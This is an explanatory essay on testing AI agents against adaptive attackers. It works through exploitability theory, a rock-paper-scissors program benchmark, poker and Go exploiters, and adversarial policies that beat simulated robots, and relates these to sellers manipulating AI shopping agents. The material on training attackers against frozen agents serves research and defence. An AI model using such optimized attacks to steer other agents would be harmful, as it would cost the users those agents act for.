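# Does resistance to a fixed set of manipulators carry over to adaptive ones?

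## The question and the game theory it needs

An AI agent is a program that acts on someone's behalf. It reads web pages, sends messages, makes offers and sometimes spends money, and other parties can profit by steering it. Manipulation means getting the agent to choose badly through moves or messages that the setting allows, without a stolen password or access to its code. Developers respond by hardening the agent, which means changing it through training or written instructions until the manipulations they know about fail. To check the result, they often run the agent against a fixed library, a set of scripted or frozen opponents chosen before the test and kept the same throughout. A good score against the library does not by itself establish how well the agent would resist an opponent that has practised on it.

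Purchasing agents are already on sale. Meta's Muse can browse, choose and check out for a shopper (Sataua, 2026, *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out*). OpenAI's Dots, which complete tasks on a user's computer, became available on a cheaper subscription in December 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Suppose the developer of such an agent writes fifty sales tricks, such as countdown timers, invented reviews and a crossed-out "original" price, and trains the agent until all fifty fail. A seller then subscribes, sends the agent to a mock shop and tries ten thousand versions of one listing, keeping whatever raises the price the agent pays. The resulting listing may resemble none of the fifty tricks.

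The purchasing agent is the defender in this story and the seller is the attacker. (Many papers call the defender the "victim".) If the developer now announces that the agent resists manipulation, that could mean any of these:

- It resists held-out attackers, meaning attackers it did not train against but which nobody optimized against it either. Twenty new tricks from a different copywriter would test this.
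- It resists an adaptive attacker, one that somebody optimizes against this defender or that changes tactics in response to it. The seller with the mock shop is one.
- It resists re-attack. The developer finds the seller's listing and hardens the agent against it, the seller goes back to the mock shop and optimizes afresh, and the agent still holds.

People often confuse these claims, but evidence for one doesn't rule out failure on another. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) describes this pattern in earlier defences, where training against an adversary protected the defender from that adversary but left it open to new ones.

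### Payoffs, best responses and equilibrium

A two-player game consists of a set of strategies for each player and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. Write $\sigma$ for the defender's strategy, $\tau$ for the attacker's, and $u_D(\sigma,\tau)$ and $u_A(\sigma,\tau)$ for their expected payoffs. A player with a pure strategy always takes the same action, while a player with a mixed strategy chooses an action at random with fixed probabilities.

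In a zero-sum game, $u_D + u_A = 0$ for every outcome, so the attacker's gain is the defender's loss. Rock-paper-scissors is the usual example, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. General-sum games don't have to meet this condition. A purchase is general-sum because the buyer and seller can both gain, and their interests conflict mainly over the price.

A best response is the strategy that does best against one given, fixed strategy. The attacker's $\tau^*$ is a best response to $\sigma$ if

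$$u_A(\sigma,\tau^*) \ge u_A(\sigma,\tau) \quad \text{for every } \tau.$$

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which each is a best response to the other, so neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each option with probability one third.

For finite zero-sum games a theorem that John von Neumann proved in 1928 ties these ideas to a single number, the value of the game:

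$$v = \max_\sigma \min_\tau u_D(\sigma,\tau) = \min_\tau \max_\sigma u_D(\sigma,\tau).$$

In the standard textbook *Multiagent Systems*, Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009) explain the first expression through an order of play. The defender commits to a strategy, then the other side observes the strategy, but not the outcome of any random draw, and picks the reply that hurts the defender most. This is close to what happens when a company releases an agent and a seller subscribes to it.

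Exploitability is how far a strategy falls short of the value when it meets its worst opponent:

$$e(\sigma) = v - \min_\tau u_D(\sigma,\tau).$$

Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) use this definition for one player in *Approximate Exploitability*. For a pair of strategies, they average the shortfall over the two players, whereas other papers add it up, so figures from different papers aren't always comparable. An equilibrium strategy has exploitability zero, but it can still be a poor way to win. Timbers and colleagues point out that in rock-paper-scissors, the uniform random player only ties on average with an opponent that always throws Rock, even though that opponent is easy to beat.

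### A library with two members

Let $L$ be the library. Its members are some of the attacker's possible strategies, and a minimum over some of them cannot be lower than the minimum over all of them:

$$\min_{\tau \in L} u_D(\sigma,\tau) \;\ge\; \min_{\text{all } \tau} u_D(\sigma,\tau).$$

Apart from sampling noise, the worst result over a library can understate the true worst result but never overstate it. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) reserves "exploitability" for the maximum over all policies and calls the maximum over a fixed set of programs "within-population exploitability". Choosing a library member at random before each game can't give a worse expected result than the worst member does, because the expected payoff is an average of the payoffs against the members.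 Switching between members partway through a game, in response to the defender, is a new strategy and may well lie outside the library.

Rock-paper-scissors can show how big the gap can get. Suppose the library contains two attackers, always Rock and always Paper, and the developer trains the defender for the best worst case over the library. Let the defender throw Rock, Paper and Scissors with probabilities $r$, $p$ and $s$. Against always Rock it earns $p - s$, because Paper wins and Scissors loses. Against always Paper it earns $s - r$, because Scissors wins and Rock loses. Throwing Rock helps against neither, so $r = 0$ and $p + s = 1$. The smaller of the two payoffs is largest when they are equal, and solving $p - s = s$ gives $p = 2/3$ and $s = 1/3$. This defender earns +1/3 per throw against both attackers, which is the best worst case any strategy can achieve over this library.

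Against always Scissors it earns $0 \times \tfrac13 - 1 \times \tfrac23 = -2/3$.

A less careful developer might train for the average score against the library, which would produce a defender that always throws Paper. The table compares both defenders with the equilibrium strategy, showing payoffs per throw.

| Defender | vs Rock | vs Paper | vs Scissors | Worst over library | Worst over all strategies |
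|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 2/3 Paper, 1/3 Scissors | +1/3 | +1/3 | −2/3 | +1/3 | −2/3 |
| 1/3 each | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Anyone choosing among these defenders by their worst score against the library would pick the mixture, which loses two throws in three to an opponent outside the library. Always Paper has the highest average score against the library, but it is also the most exploitable defender. The only defender that nobody can exploit doesn't rank first by either score, because it doesn't take advantage of Rock and Paper specialists.

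Held-out attackers might not reveal the problem either. The 2/3–1/3 mixture has an expected payoff of $1/3 - q$ per throw against an opponent that throws Scissors with probability $q$, however the opponent splits its other throws between Rock and Paper. It therefore comes out ahead on average against every opponent that throws Scissors less than a third of the time. A tester who wrote new attackers in the style of the old ones, favouring Rock and Paper, would see the defender beat all of them and might reasonably conclude that its resistance generalizes. An attacker optimized against the mixture would throw Scissors every time, because the mixture never throws Rock.

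Hardening the defender against the attack that worked, always Scissors, can mean two things. If the developer retrains it against always Scissors alone, it learns to throw Rock every time and then loses every throw to always Paper, which was in the original library. If the developer instead adds always Scissors to the library and solves for the worst case again, the defender throws each move with probability one third, and attacking it again reveals no weakness.

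### Adding each new attack to the library

The second repair succeeds because rock-paper-scissors has only three pure strategies and the library now holds them all. In bigger games, a developer can keep adding attacks for a long time, and the defender may not improve steadily.

*Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example. Both players start with only the first of three strategies. The second strategy beats the first by 1, so exploitability, summed over the two players, is 2. Each player then adds the second strategy, and in the equilibrium of this two-strategy game both always play it. But the third strategy beats the second by 2, so total exploitability rises to 4, even though each player is playing optimally against the strategies added so far.

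Their remedy is to restrict the defender to strategies it has and leave the opponent unrestricted. If $\Pi$ is the defender's current set of strategies and $\Delta(\Pi)$ the mixtures over it, the defender solves

$$\max_{\sigma \in \Delta(\Pi)} \; \min_{\text{all } \tau} \; u_D(\sigma,\tau).$$

In the example, this gives the first strategy with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3, for a total exploitability of 4/3. With exact solutions, exploitability then never rises from one round to the next. But the inner minimum is over everything the attacker could do, so computing it requires a search for the best attack on the current defender. People use a fixed library largely to avoid that search.

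Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, prove that the difficulty extends to a whole class of procedures. These procedures grow a set of strategies by repeatedly adding a best response to some mixture of its members, and they choose the mixture using only payoffs among current members. For any such rule for choosing the mixture, and any number $N$, there is a zero-sum game with $N$ pure strategies on which the procedure either fails to reach equilibrium or reaches it only after adding every strategy. A rule with access to payoffs from the full game can reach equilibrium on some of the same games within a few rounds, so the first kind of rule is limited by missing information about strategies outside the set. Zhang and colleagues built these games as worst cases, and McAleer and colleagues note that in many games the basic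 procedure stops well before it has added every strategy. However, a developer can't tell which kind of game this is from the payoffs within a library.

### Why a frozen defender is easier to attack

Searching for a best response sounds like a hard multi-agent problem. With a fixed defender it isn't one. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, set out the reduction for games that unfold over time. In each state $s$ the attacker picks an action $a_A$, the defender picks $a_D$, and the game moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s, a_A, a_D)$. If the defender follows a fixed policy $\pi_D$, the attacker can fold it into the rules of the world:

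$$P_A(s' \mid s, a_A) = \sum_{a_D} \pi_D(a_D \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a_A, a_D).$$

The defender no longer appears on the left-hand side. This leaves a Markov decision process, the standard model of one agent acting in an environment with stable rules, in which the attacker wants the policy that maximizes its expected total reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error, applies directly. The attacker can learn without the defender's weights or source code by playing many times and observing the results.

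In self-play, by contrast, an agent trains against current or earlier copies of itself, so its opponent changes as it learns. In rock-paper-scissors, the two can cycle from Rock to Paper to Scissors and back without either becoming harder to exploit. Self-play has produced some very strong game programs, but Gleave and colleagues note that it may fail to converge, or may settle into a local equilibrium, where neither side gains from small changes although a quite different strategy would win. An attacker that trains from scratch against a frozen copy of the agent can explore strategies far from that equilibrium.

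Freezing is a realistic assumption. Gleave and colleagues observe that developers of safety-critical systems validate a model and then fix it, so that retraining doesn't introduce new faults. A language-model agent that remembers the conversation can also count as frozen if the rule that turns a history into a reply stays the same, but the state must then include the history. The reduction would fail for an agent that keeps learning from its customers. Frequent updates shorten the time an attack remains useful, but each version stays fixed while it is in service.

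The reduction also yields a test in which an evaluator freezes the agent, trains an attacker against it and records how well the attacker does. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this procedure for a fighting game and uses the trained attacker's success rate to estimate exploitability. Against one baseline, the attacker won more than nine fights in ten from either side of the screen. Learned attackers only approximate a best response, so their success rate gives a lower bound on exploitability but no upper bound. An attack may fail because the agent is hard to exploit or because training did not find a strong enough attacker.

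Timbers and colleagues point out that such a test can also measure how much training an attacker needs before it wins. A strong chess program that loses to one very clever line of play and a program that always resigns are equally exploitable, since a perfect opponent beats both every time. But the first is a better program, and an attacker needs more training to beat it. An attack success rate (the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches its goal) therefore means little without the attack budget, which is the compute, queries or rounds that the attacker may use. Papers often give this budget as a share of the resources used to train the defender.

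### What games can and cannot show about manipulation

Most of the clean evidence on adaptive attackers comes from games. A Go program differs from a shopping assistant, but some of the argument applies to both. The library inequality is a fact about minimums, so it holds in either setting. The reduction needs a fixed defender and an attacker that can practise, whether the moves are stones on a board or sentences in a product listing.

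The attacker's access is also similar. Gleave and colleagues motivate their work with driving, negotiation and automated trading, where an attacker cannot directly edit what the defender sees. A trader can send orders that show up in a rival's market data but can't alter anybody else's orders. A seller can likewise do damage only through its own listing and messages. Games also have a clear score, and experimenters can calculate exploitability exactly in small games, so they can tell a real weakness from a poor result in one match.

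Persuasion fits the rock-paper-scissors analogy less well. In a two-player zero-sum game, a defender with an equilibrium strategy loses nothing in the worst case by ignoring what its opponent says. A purchasing agent that ignored sellers would be safe from manipulation but useless, because sellers know things it needs to know, such as what is in stock and whether the shoes run small. The agent has to let some messages influence its decisions and judge correctly which ones should.

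Open-ended language makes the set of possible attacks too large to list, and there is usually no known value $v$ against which to measure a shortfall. A larger set of attacks leaves room for more undetected weaknesses, but a language model that has learned why a countdown timer is irrelevant may also resist a whole family of pressure tactics it never trained on. Game-playing networks have no obvious counterpart to that kind of generalization, so their failure rates should not be assumed to hold for language-model agents. A simple spending cap also blocks some attacks, however well the seller words them.

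Gleave and colleagues study only zero-sum games because even the optimal policy may be exploitable in collaborative activities such as driving, where the players' goals partly agree. A car that brakes for pedestrians can be stopped by anyone who steps into the road, but it should still brake. In general-sum games, the opponent that harms the defender most may also differ from the one that does best for itself. The most harmful seller might take the money and send a broken product, or refuse to sell at all, while a seller seeking profit may do neither. *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games* (2020) therefore reports exploitability in zero-sum games, but in general-sum games it reports the payoff a strategy earns against an opponent that best-responds for its own benefit.

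With more than two players, even a low exploitability figure can mislead. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020), which studies a seven-player board game of shifting alliances, gives the example of agents that all play pre-arranged moves and gang up on anyone who deviates. Such agents would be hard to exploit without being good at the game. For a purchasing agent, it therefore makes sense to measure what its user pays and gets when a self-interested seller has practised against it, and to compare this with what the same user would have paid and got with an ordinary seller.

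## Forty-three scripted rock-paper-scissors programs and trained exploiters

When two programs play a thousand rounds of rock-paper-scissors, throwing at random is still an equilibrium, but most programs' throws follow patterns, and an opponent that detects them can win hundreds of points. In the early 2000s Darse Billings ran two tournaments for such programs and told entrants in advance that some of the programs would be weak. A good entry therefore had to find patterns in its opponents' throws while hiding its own.

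Lanctot and colleagues turned 43 of these programs into a benchmark. It contains 18 simple "seed" programs and 25 entries, including the winners of both tournaments. A match lasts 1,000 throws, so results range from −1,000 to +1,000 points. Each program can see every earlier throw of the match but not who its opponent is.

Some of the seed programs ignore their opponent. Rockbot always throws Rock, R226bot throws Rock 20% of the time, Paper 20% and Scissors 60%, and Pibot follows a fixed sequence derived from the digits of pi. Others react in simple ways. Copybot throws whatever would have beaten its opponent's last throw, so an opponent can throw Rock to make Copybot throw Paper next, then win with Scissors.

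The stronger entries try to predict the opponent's next throw. Several use Markov chains, which count what an opponent tended to throw after each recent pattern of moves. Others find an earlier stretch of the match that resembles the last few throws and predict that the opponent will continue as it did then. Iocaine Powder, which won the first tournament, runs many such predictors at once and also allows for opponents that anticipate its replies. If a predictor forecasts Rock, the obvious reply is Paper. An opponent that anticipates Paper will throw Scissors, so the better reply is Rock. If the opponent anticipates that too, it will throw Paper, and the better reply is Scissors. Iocaine Powder tracks how well each way of replying would have done so far and uses the best one. Greenberg, which won the second tournament, adds more predictors to the same design.

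The library is fixed in that nobody changes the programs between tests. But many of them change tactics during a match in response to their opponent's moves, which makes the library tougher than a list of scripted tricks.

Lanctot and colleagues score each player in two ways. Population return is its average result per match against an opponent drawn at random from the 43. Within-population exploitability is its average loss to the most damaging of the 43. A high return doesn't guarantee low exploitability. Russrocker4 wins 172 points in an average match but loses an average of 530 to its most damaging opponent. Greenberg does well on both measures, with a return of 288.15 and a worst average loss of 3.65.

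### What the library missed

The benchmark also allows a direct comparison between a library and exploiters, the games literature's term for attackers that train against one defender. Lanctot and colleagues trained eight learners against each of the 43 programs, in most cases for millions of matches. Four learners used Q-learning, which keeps a table of how good each throw is in each situation. The other four used IMPALA, a reinforcement-learning method that trains a neural network. The four learners in each group saw the last 1, 3, 5 and 10 throws, respectively. Lanctot and colleagues used the best score among the eight as the program's learned exploitability.

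Against each program, the most damaging opponent in the library won an average of 316.1 points per match, while the best learner won 420.3. The library's opponents thus exposed about 75% of the known exploitability, and the share was between 50% and 100% for most programs. Lanctot and colleagues mainly relied on the library from then on because they considered its results consistent enough and it required much less computation.

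Part of the gap probably arises because a trained attacker retains what it learns from one match to the next, while a tournament program starts each match from nothing and has 1,000 throws to learn its opponent's strategy. Pibot, which bases its throws on the digits of pi, is an extreme case. The library program that does best against it takes only 81 points from it, because the digits look random without prior knowledge of the sequence. An attacker that had memorized the sequence would win all 1,000 throws.

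The figure of 420.3 is itself a lower bound. A learner that sees only ten throws cannot respond properly to a program whose next move depends on counts from the whole match. A table soon becomes impractical as the memory gets longer, since each throw has nine possible outcomes and ten throws already give $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion, situations. A neural network can use information from earlier throws, but it has to learn what to remember, and training may settle on a decent strategy and miss a much better one. Taking the best of eight learners reduces these problems but does not remove them.

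Any program that makes no random choices is fully exploitable, because an attacker could run a copy of it and know every throw in advance. One of the benchmark's better players is such a program. It uses Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, without training it on the game. The agent shows the model the history of the match, takes its most likely prediction of the opponent's next throw and plays the move that beats it. Its population return is 201.0, and no opponent in the library takes more than 45.8 points from it. An attacker with a copy of Chinchilla and the prompt could take about 1,000, more than twenty times as much. Lanctot and colleagues didn't run this attack, and an attacker without a copy would have to learn to imitate the model, which could take a lot of resources.

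### An agent trained on the library

An agent called PopRL is the closest thing in the benchmark to a hardened defender. In each training match, it plays either one of the 43 programs, picked at random, or a second PopRL agent that is also learning. It also has to guess which opponent it is facing, which helps it learn the right reply to each. The second agent is included to exploit weaknesses that the first might develop while learning to beat the programs.

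PopRL reached a population return of 258.00 and a within-population exploitability of 10.98, which would put it between second and third place among the 43 programs, although it couldn't beat the top two. Its exploitability was only slightly above the 9.31 measured in the same paper for a uniform random player, whose true exploitability is zero. The random player scored above zero because the measure takes the highest of 43 noisy averages, which always includes some luck. Testing PopRL against these programs can therefore reveal almost nothing more about its weaknesses.

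PopRL's resistance to an adaptive attacker is unknown. Lanctot and colleagues report no new attacker trained against the finished agent. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later study on the same 43 programs, leaves PopRL out because it compares its own method only with earlier agents that had not trained on the programs.

PopRL's resistance to a newly trained attacker can't be estimated by assuming that the library again reveals 75% of the problem, because that figure comes from programs that had not been optimized against the library. PopRL trained on the same 43 opponents that later produced its score, so training could easily have removed the weaknesses they could exploit and was less likely to remove others. The sparring partner makes this less worrying, but it trained against a PopRL that was still changing and also had to learn to play the 43 programs.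 An attacker trained from scratch against a frozen PopRL would only have to learn to beat that one fixed opponent.

For the benchmark's held-out test, Lanctot and colleagues trained a different agent, IMPALA, against 33 of the programs and tested it on the other 10, repeating this for 50 splits. IMPALA won about 220 points per match when trained against all 43 programs, but 120 to 130 against programs held out of training. Adding the guess-the-opponent task raised the held-out result by 11 to 16 points.

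So more than half of the skill carried over, which suggests that the programs share habits. A separate prediction test supports this. A network trained to predict the throws of 30 programs was right 69.1% of the time in games among them and 55.7% in games among the remaining 13, compared with 33% for guessing. However, the held-out programs were not designed to beat this particular agent. Its games against them measured how well it finds weaknesses in unfamiliar programs, which it could do well while having a serious weakness of its own.

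### Winning and being unexploitable

Uniform random play has an expected return of zero against every opponent. The random program still ranks 17th of 43 on the benchmark's combined score, which weights return and worst loss equally, ahead of many programs whose attempts to outguess opponents can be exploited. Some learning algorithms perform about the same as random play. Q-learning with a ten-throw memory, trained against another learner of the same kind, had a return of −0.52 and a worst loss of 8.62.

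Recent work by Hennes and colleagues shows the opposite risk, that a mixture of programs can have a good average return and still lose heavily to a particular opponent. Their method asks Gemini 2.5 Pro to write a program that beats the current mixture, adds that program to the set, and repeats this for 20 rounds. When the model was given the opponents' source code and could revise its program after a loss, the final mixture's average return was 159.8 and its worst loss against the 43 scripted programs was 37.7. With no information about opponents and no chance to revise, the average return was still 135.3, but the worst loss rose to 614.2.

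The table sets these players side by side, in points per match.

| Player | Population return | Worst loss within the library | True exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | 288 | 4 | Unknown |
| PopRL | 258 | 11 | Unknown |
| Chinchilla agent | 201 | 46 | About 1,000 |
| Gemini programs, with opponents' code and revision | 160 | 38 | Unknown |
| Gemini programs, no opponent information | 135 | 614 | At least 614 |
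| Uniform random | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Always Rock | −610 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A player that exploits R226bot's habits can lose heavily to an opponent that adapts. R226bot throws Scissors 60% of the time, so always throwing Rock earns $0.6 - 0.2 = 0.4$ points per throw, or 400 per match. But a player that always throws Rock loses all 1,000 points to an opponent that switches to Paper. Throwing Rock two-thirds of the time and Scissors one-third reduces the winnings against R226bot by a third, to about 267 points per match, and cuts the worst possible loss by two-thirds, to 333.

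How a player hedges also affects how much it can lose. A player that throws Rock on two-thirds of its turns and plays uniformly at random on the rest earns the same 267 points. But an opponent that always plays Paper wins 667 points from it, twice as many as from the Rock–Scissors mixture.

The restricted Nash response is the general method for finding good hedges. The player builds a model of its opponent and solves a game in which the opponent must follow the model with probability $p$ and can play anything with probability $1-p$. At $p=0$ the solution is an equilibrium strategy, and at $p=1$ it is a best response to the model. Against R226bot, any $p$ between about 0.56 and 0.83 gives the Rock–Scissors mixture.

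Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, measured this trade-off in Leduc hold'em, a two-player poker game with a six-card deck. Against an opponent that strayed slightly from equilibrium at many decision points, a restricted response with $p = 0.5$ won 46% as much as the best response and was 6% as exploitable, though the trade-off varied a lot between opponents. They also tried mixing the equilibrium strategy with a best response to the same model, which had an exploitability of 2.04 chips per hand, compared with 0.15 for their own method.

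Their method has a safety check that doesn't use a library. Before the agent plays a new strategy, it computes the exact best response to that strategy and discards the strategy if the expected loss would exceed a budget set by the user. The limit on expected loss therefore holds against every opponent, even one that knows the strategy in advance. If the agent misreads its opponent, it still wins less than it could have. The agent has to search the whole game to find the best response, which is feasible only in small games.

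### Local best response in poker

Heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker, has more than $10^{160}$ decision points. Nobody can compute a best response in a game that large, so for years researchers ranked poker programs by playing them against each other. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, proposed local best response, a substitute that takes much less computation.

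The attacker needs to be able to look up how likely the defender is to take each action with each possible hand. It starts by assuming that every two-card hand the defender could hold is equally likely. After each of the defender's actions, it multiplies the probability of each hand by the chance that the defender would take that action with that hand, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. For example, if the defender rarely bets with weak cards, a bet makes strong hands more likely.

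When it is the attacker's turn, it estimates what each action is worth on the assumption that both players will merely check or call for the rest of the hand. Let $P$ be the chips in the pot, $c$ the cost of calling, $f$ the probability that the defender folds to a raise of size $a$, and $w$ the attacker's chance of winning if the defender stays in. The raise is then worth

$$U(a) = fP + (1-f)\,\big[\,w\,(P+a) - (1-w)\,(c+a)\,\big].$$

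The attacker compares this with the value of calling and with zero, the value of folding, then takes the best option. It looks only one action ahead, so it often misses better plans. But it always plays legal poker, so its average winnings are a lower bound on the defender's exploitability.

Lisý and Bowling ran local best response, which is built to beat the program it plays, against four programs from the annual computer poker competition. Two were University of Alberta entries from 2013 and 2014, and the other two, Slumbot and Act1, came second and third in 2016. They didn't test the 2016 winner. Poker researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per hand. Fewer than 24 of these units separated the top three programs in 2016, but local best response won more than 3,180 from each of the four it played. That is over four times the 750 units a player loses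 by folding every hand.

The ranking changed as well. Slumbot beat Act1 in the competition, yet Act1 was the less exploitable of the two in these tests.

Another of their test programs shows how misleading a restricted set of attacks can be. It used full information about the cards, but its designers had solved the game for only four actions: fold, call, bet the size of the pot and go all in. Against an opponent limited to those four, it loses only 90 units per hand, even if that opponent plays an exact best response. Local best response, which could use 56 actions in the last two betting rounds, won 2,403 units per hand. The program lost so much more because it treated unfamiliar bets as similar ones from its own list.

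An attack can also fail against an exploitable defender. Against the same program, local best response with the four familiar actions lost 536 units per hand, although a better attacker would have won 90. Results also depend heavily on the attack's settings. With all 56 actions available from the start of the hand, the method won 763 units from Slumbot. When Lisý and Bowling made it check or call through the first two rounds, it won 3,763, because it no longer made large bets before it had much information about the defender's cards.

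### Learning the best response

Timbers and colleagues wanted a method that didn't depend on poker expertise. Their attacker searches several moves ahead, concentrating on the most promising of many possible continuations. During the search, the defender replies according to its real strategy, and the attacker samples the defender's hidden cards from the exact probabilities that this strategy implies. A neural network learns from finished games how good each position is for the attacker, so the search doesn't need to assume that everyone will check and call. The method requires a lot of computing power, with each experiment using roughly 132 of Google's specialized AI chips.

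The first tests used strategies whose true exploitability was known. Against approximate equilibrium strategies in seven small games, the attacker found between 94.9% and 99.9% of the exact exploitability. It also usually came close against simple poker strategies that ignore their cards. Against a player that always calls in limit hold'em, where bet sizes are fixed, it found 2,270 of a possible 2,330 units, or 97%. Its weakest result was 77%, against a player that always raises in no-limit hold'em, but that figure is probably too low because it is measured against an upper bound on the true value.

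In larger games there is no exact figure to check against. The learned attacker, which needed no poker knowledge, won 1,259 units per hand against a reconstruction of Slumbot. Local best response, which is specialized for poker, won less than that without special restrictions, but at its best settings it found a much bigger weakness and won 4,020 units per hand.

Timbers and colleagues trained two Go agents using the method of AlphaZero, a program that learns by self-play and looks ahead before each move. The agents differed only in how they learned to judge positions. One learned from the final result of each game, and the other from its own estimate 25 steps later. The agent that learned from final results won 23% of their direct games, so choosing by match results would have favored the other agent. But the trained attacker won only about 20% of its games against the agent that learned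 from final results, compared with about 40% against the other.

Then they improved the attacker's training. Beating an agent that looks ahead 800 times per move is a hard place to start, so they first let the attacker practise on a version with one look-ahead, then 10, 50, 100, 200 and 400, and finally the full 800. Its success rate rose to around 90%. An evaluator who had stopped at 20% might have called the defender fairly robust. Since the earlier 20% and 40% were only lower bounds, even the conclusion about which agent is more exploitable remains provisional. (Attackers later beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, in a similar way.)

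Trained attackers have become a common test since then, with very different results. *VGC-Bench* (2025) tested agents for competitive Pokémon. The strongest agent won matches against a player who had qualified for the world championships. But in each of four settings, an attacker trained against the top agent was winning nearly every game after three million steps. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained attackers against successive frozen versions of an agent for Liar's Poker, a bidding and bluffing game. The attackers' profit fell to about 0.25 units per round against the later versions. This is encouraging, but the attackers were fairly small networks, and a stronger one might have earned more.

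### Head-to-head losses are a poor guide

An equilibrium strategy is a poor test of whether a defender can be exploited, because it isn't designed to exploit mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, even a player that always throws Rock would tie against it on average.

Equilibrium strategies in poker gain from some of an opponent's mistakes, but less than a best response would. In 100-hand Leduc matches, Hennes and colleagues found that a near-equilibrium strategy won 62 points from a player that always calls, while the best version of their language-model-written programs won 110. A best response would have won at least 110, so the near-equilibrium strategy won at most about 56% of what was possible.

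The way a paper counts exploitability can distort such comparisons. The widely used OpenSpiel software adds up the figures for both players, so the total has to be halved to get exploitability per player, as *StratFormer* (2026) explains. For example, if an agent loses 1 chip per game to an equilibrium opponent and the software shows an exploitability of 4, a best response would win 2 chips per game. The equilibrium opponent therefore wins half of what a best response would, but using the unhalved total would make it look like a quarter.

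In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained a poker agent on a varied pool of weak opponents. The agent learned to exploit weak players it had never met and did no worse than before against equilibrium play. That is real progress in beating weak players, but an agent can play well against an equilibrium opponent and still have a weakness that a trained attacker would find.

Hennes and colleagues reported a low exploitability of 4.4 points per match for the best version of their Leduc programs. But their library had only three members: a near-equilibrium strategy, a player that always calls, and one that folds whenever it can. The programs always did worst against the near-equilibrium strategy. They win so much against the player that always calls because they adapt to their opponent's habits. An attacker that knew this could always call for a while and then switch strategies,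 which no member of the library does.

A learned best response can also be part of the defender's training. *ApproxED* (Martin and Sandholm, 2023) trains a strategy together with a network that takes the strategy as input and outputs an approximate best response. The strategy is trained to lower its estimated exploitability, while the network is trained to raise it. Because the network learns responses to many different strategies, it doesn't have to be retrained from scratch each time the defender changes. The method outperformed earlier ones on a range of games with continuous choices, such as amounts of money or positions in space. Its estimate of exploitability is still limited by the quality of the network's responses.

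## Simulated robots hardened against one adversary

PopRL, the agent trained on the rock-paper-scissors library, never faced an attacker trained against its finished version. Gleave and colleagues ran that kind of test on simulated robots in 2019. They trained an attacker against each of several existing agents, hardened one of those agents, and then attacked it again.

The defenders came from researchers at OpenAI, who had built a set of two-player contests in a physics simulator. In You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line while a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. Kick and Defend is a penalty shootout. In the two sumo games, one with humanoids and one with four-legged "ants", the robots try to knock each other over on a round platform. Each robot senses its own joints and contact forces, as well as the positions of its opponent's joints.

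These defenders had learned by self-play against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents, for 680 to 1,360 million time steps. Gleave and colleagues froze each defender and trained an attacker against it for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the defender's training. The attacker's only reward came at the end of a match, positive for a win and negative for a loss or draw.

Training one attacker took about eight hours on four processor cores. The whole process took more computation, because the team first tried 100 random combinations of training settings on two of the games, and it kept the best of five attackers for each defender. Reusing those settings would avoid most of the extra computation.

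In the blocking game, the attacker won 86% of matches, compared with 47% for the normal blocker. It dropped to the ground and lay in a contorted position, never standing up or touching the runner, and the runner fell over with nothing in its way. *Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, a separate reimplementation, produced an attacker that won 71% of blocking matches in much the same way.

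Results in the other games were more mixed. In the penalty shootout, an attacking goalkeeper won 93% of matches against a kicker that a normal goalkeeper beat 80% of the time. In sumo, a humanoid wrestler loses as soon as it falls, so the attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the platform. One defender fell over in 88% of matches while trying to tackle it. Against the other two defenders, the attacker won 62% and 45% of matches, less often than normal opponents did.

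### Why lying down works

Gleave and colleagues tested whether the runner lost simply because it had never met an opponent on the ground and would fail against anything unfamiliar. They used two untrained opponents, one that moved at random and one that lay lifeless. Each won less than 1% of matches in the blocking and sumo games, so strange behaviour alone was not enough to beat these defenders. In the penalty shootout the same two opponents won 30% to 50% of matches, presumably because the kicker often misses an undefended goal, so the attacker's 93% is less impressive than it looks.

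A second control tested whether the attacker was winning by physically getting in the way. The team masked the runner by replacing its information about the opponent's joints with a fixed value from a typical starting position. The masked runner won 99% of matches against the attacker, while the same runner unmasked won 14%, so the attacker was winning through its effect on the runner's observations.

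Masking isn't a usable defence, though, because the masked runner won 22% of matches against the normal blocker, compared with 52% for the unmasked runner.

The team also recorded the activations in the defenders' networks, the numbers that a network's units produce as it processes an input, during matches against a normal opponent and fitted a statistical model to them. Under this model, activations from matches against the attacker were the least probable. But those from matches against the random opponent were only slightly more probable, and the random opponent hardly ever won at sumo or blocking. So unusual activations may be part of how the attack works, but they don't explain it by themselves.

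Gleave and colleagues suggest that future work could detect attackers by the unusual activations they produce. Such a detector could raise many false alarms, because in humanoid sumo two ordinary opponents produced activations that looked as unusual as those from random play.

An attacker's success may also depend on how much of the defender's input it controls. A humanoid's joint positions take 24 numbers to describe and an ant's take 15, and the attackers did much worse in ant sumo than in humanoid sumo. This fits the idea that controlling a larger input gives an attacker more ways to confuse the defender. But this compares only two body types, and a four-legged robot is probably harder to topple anyway.

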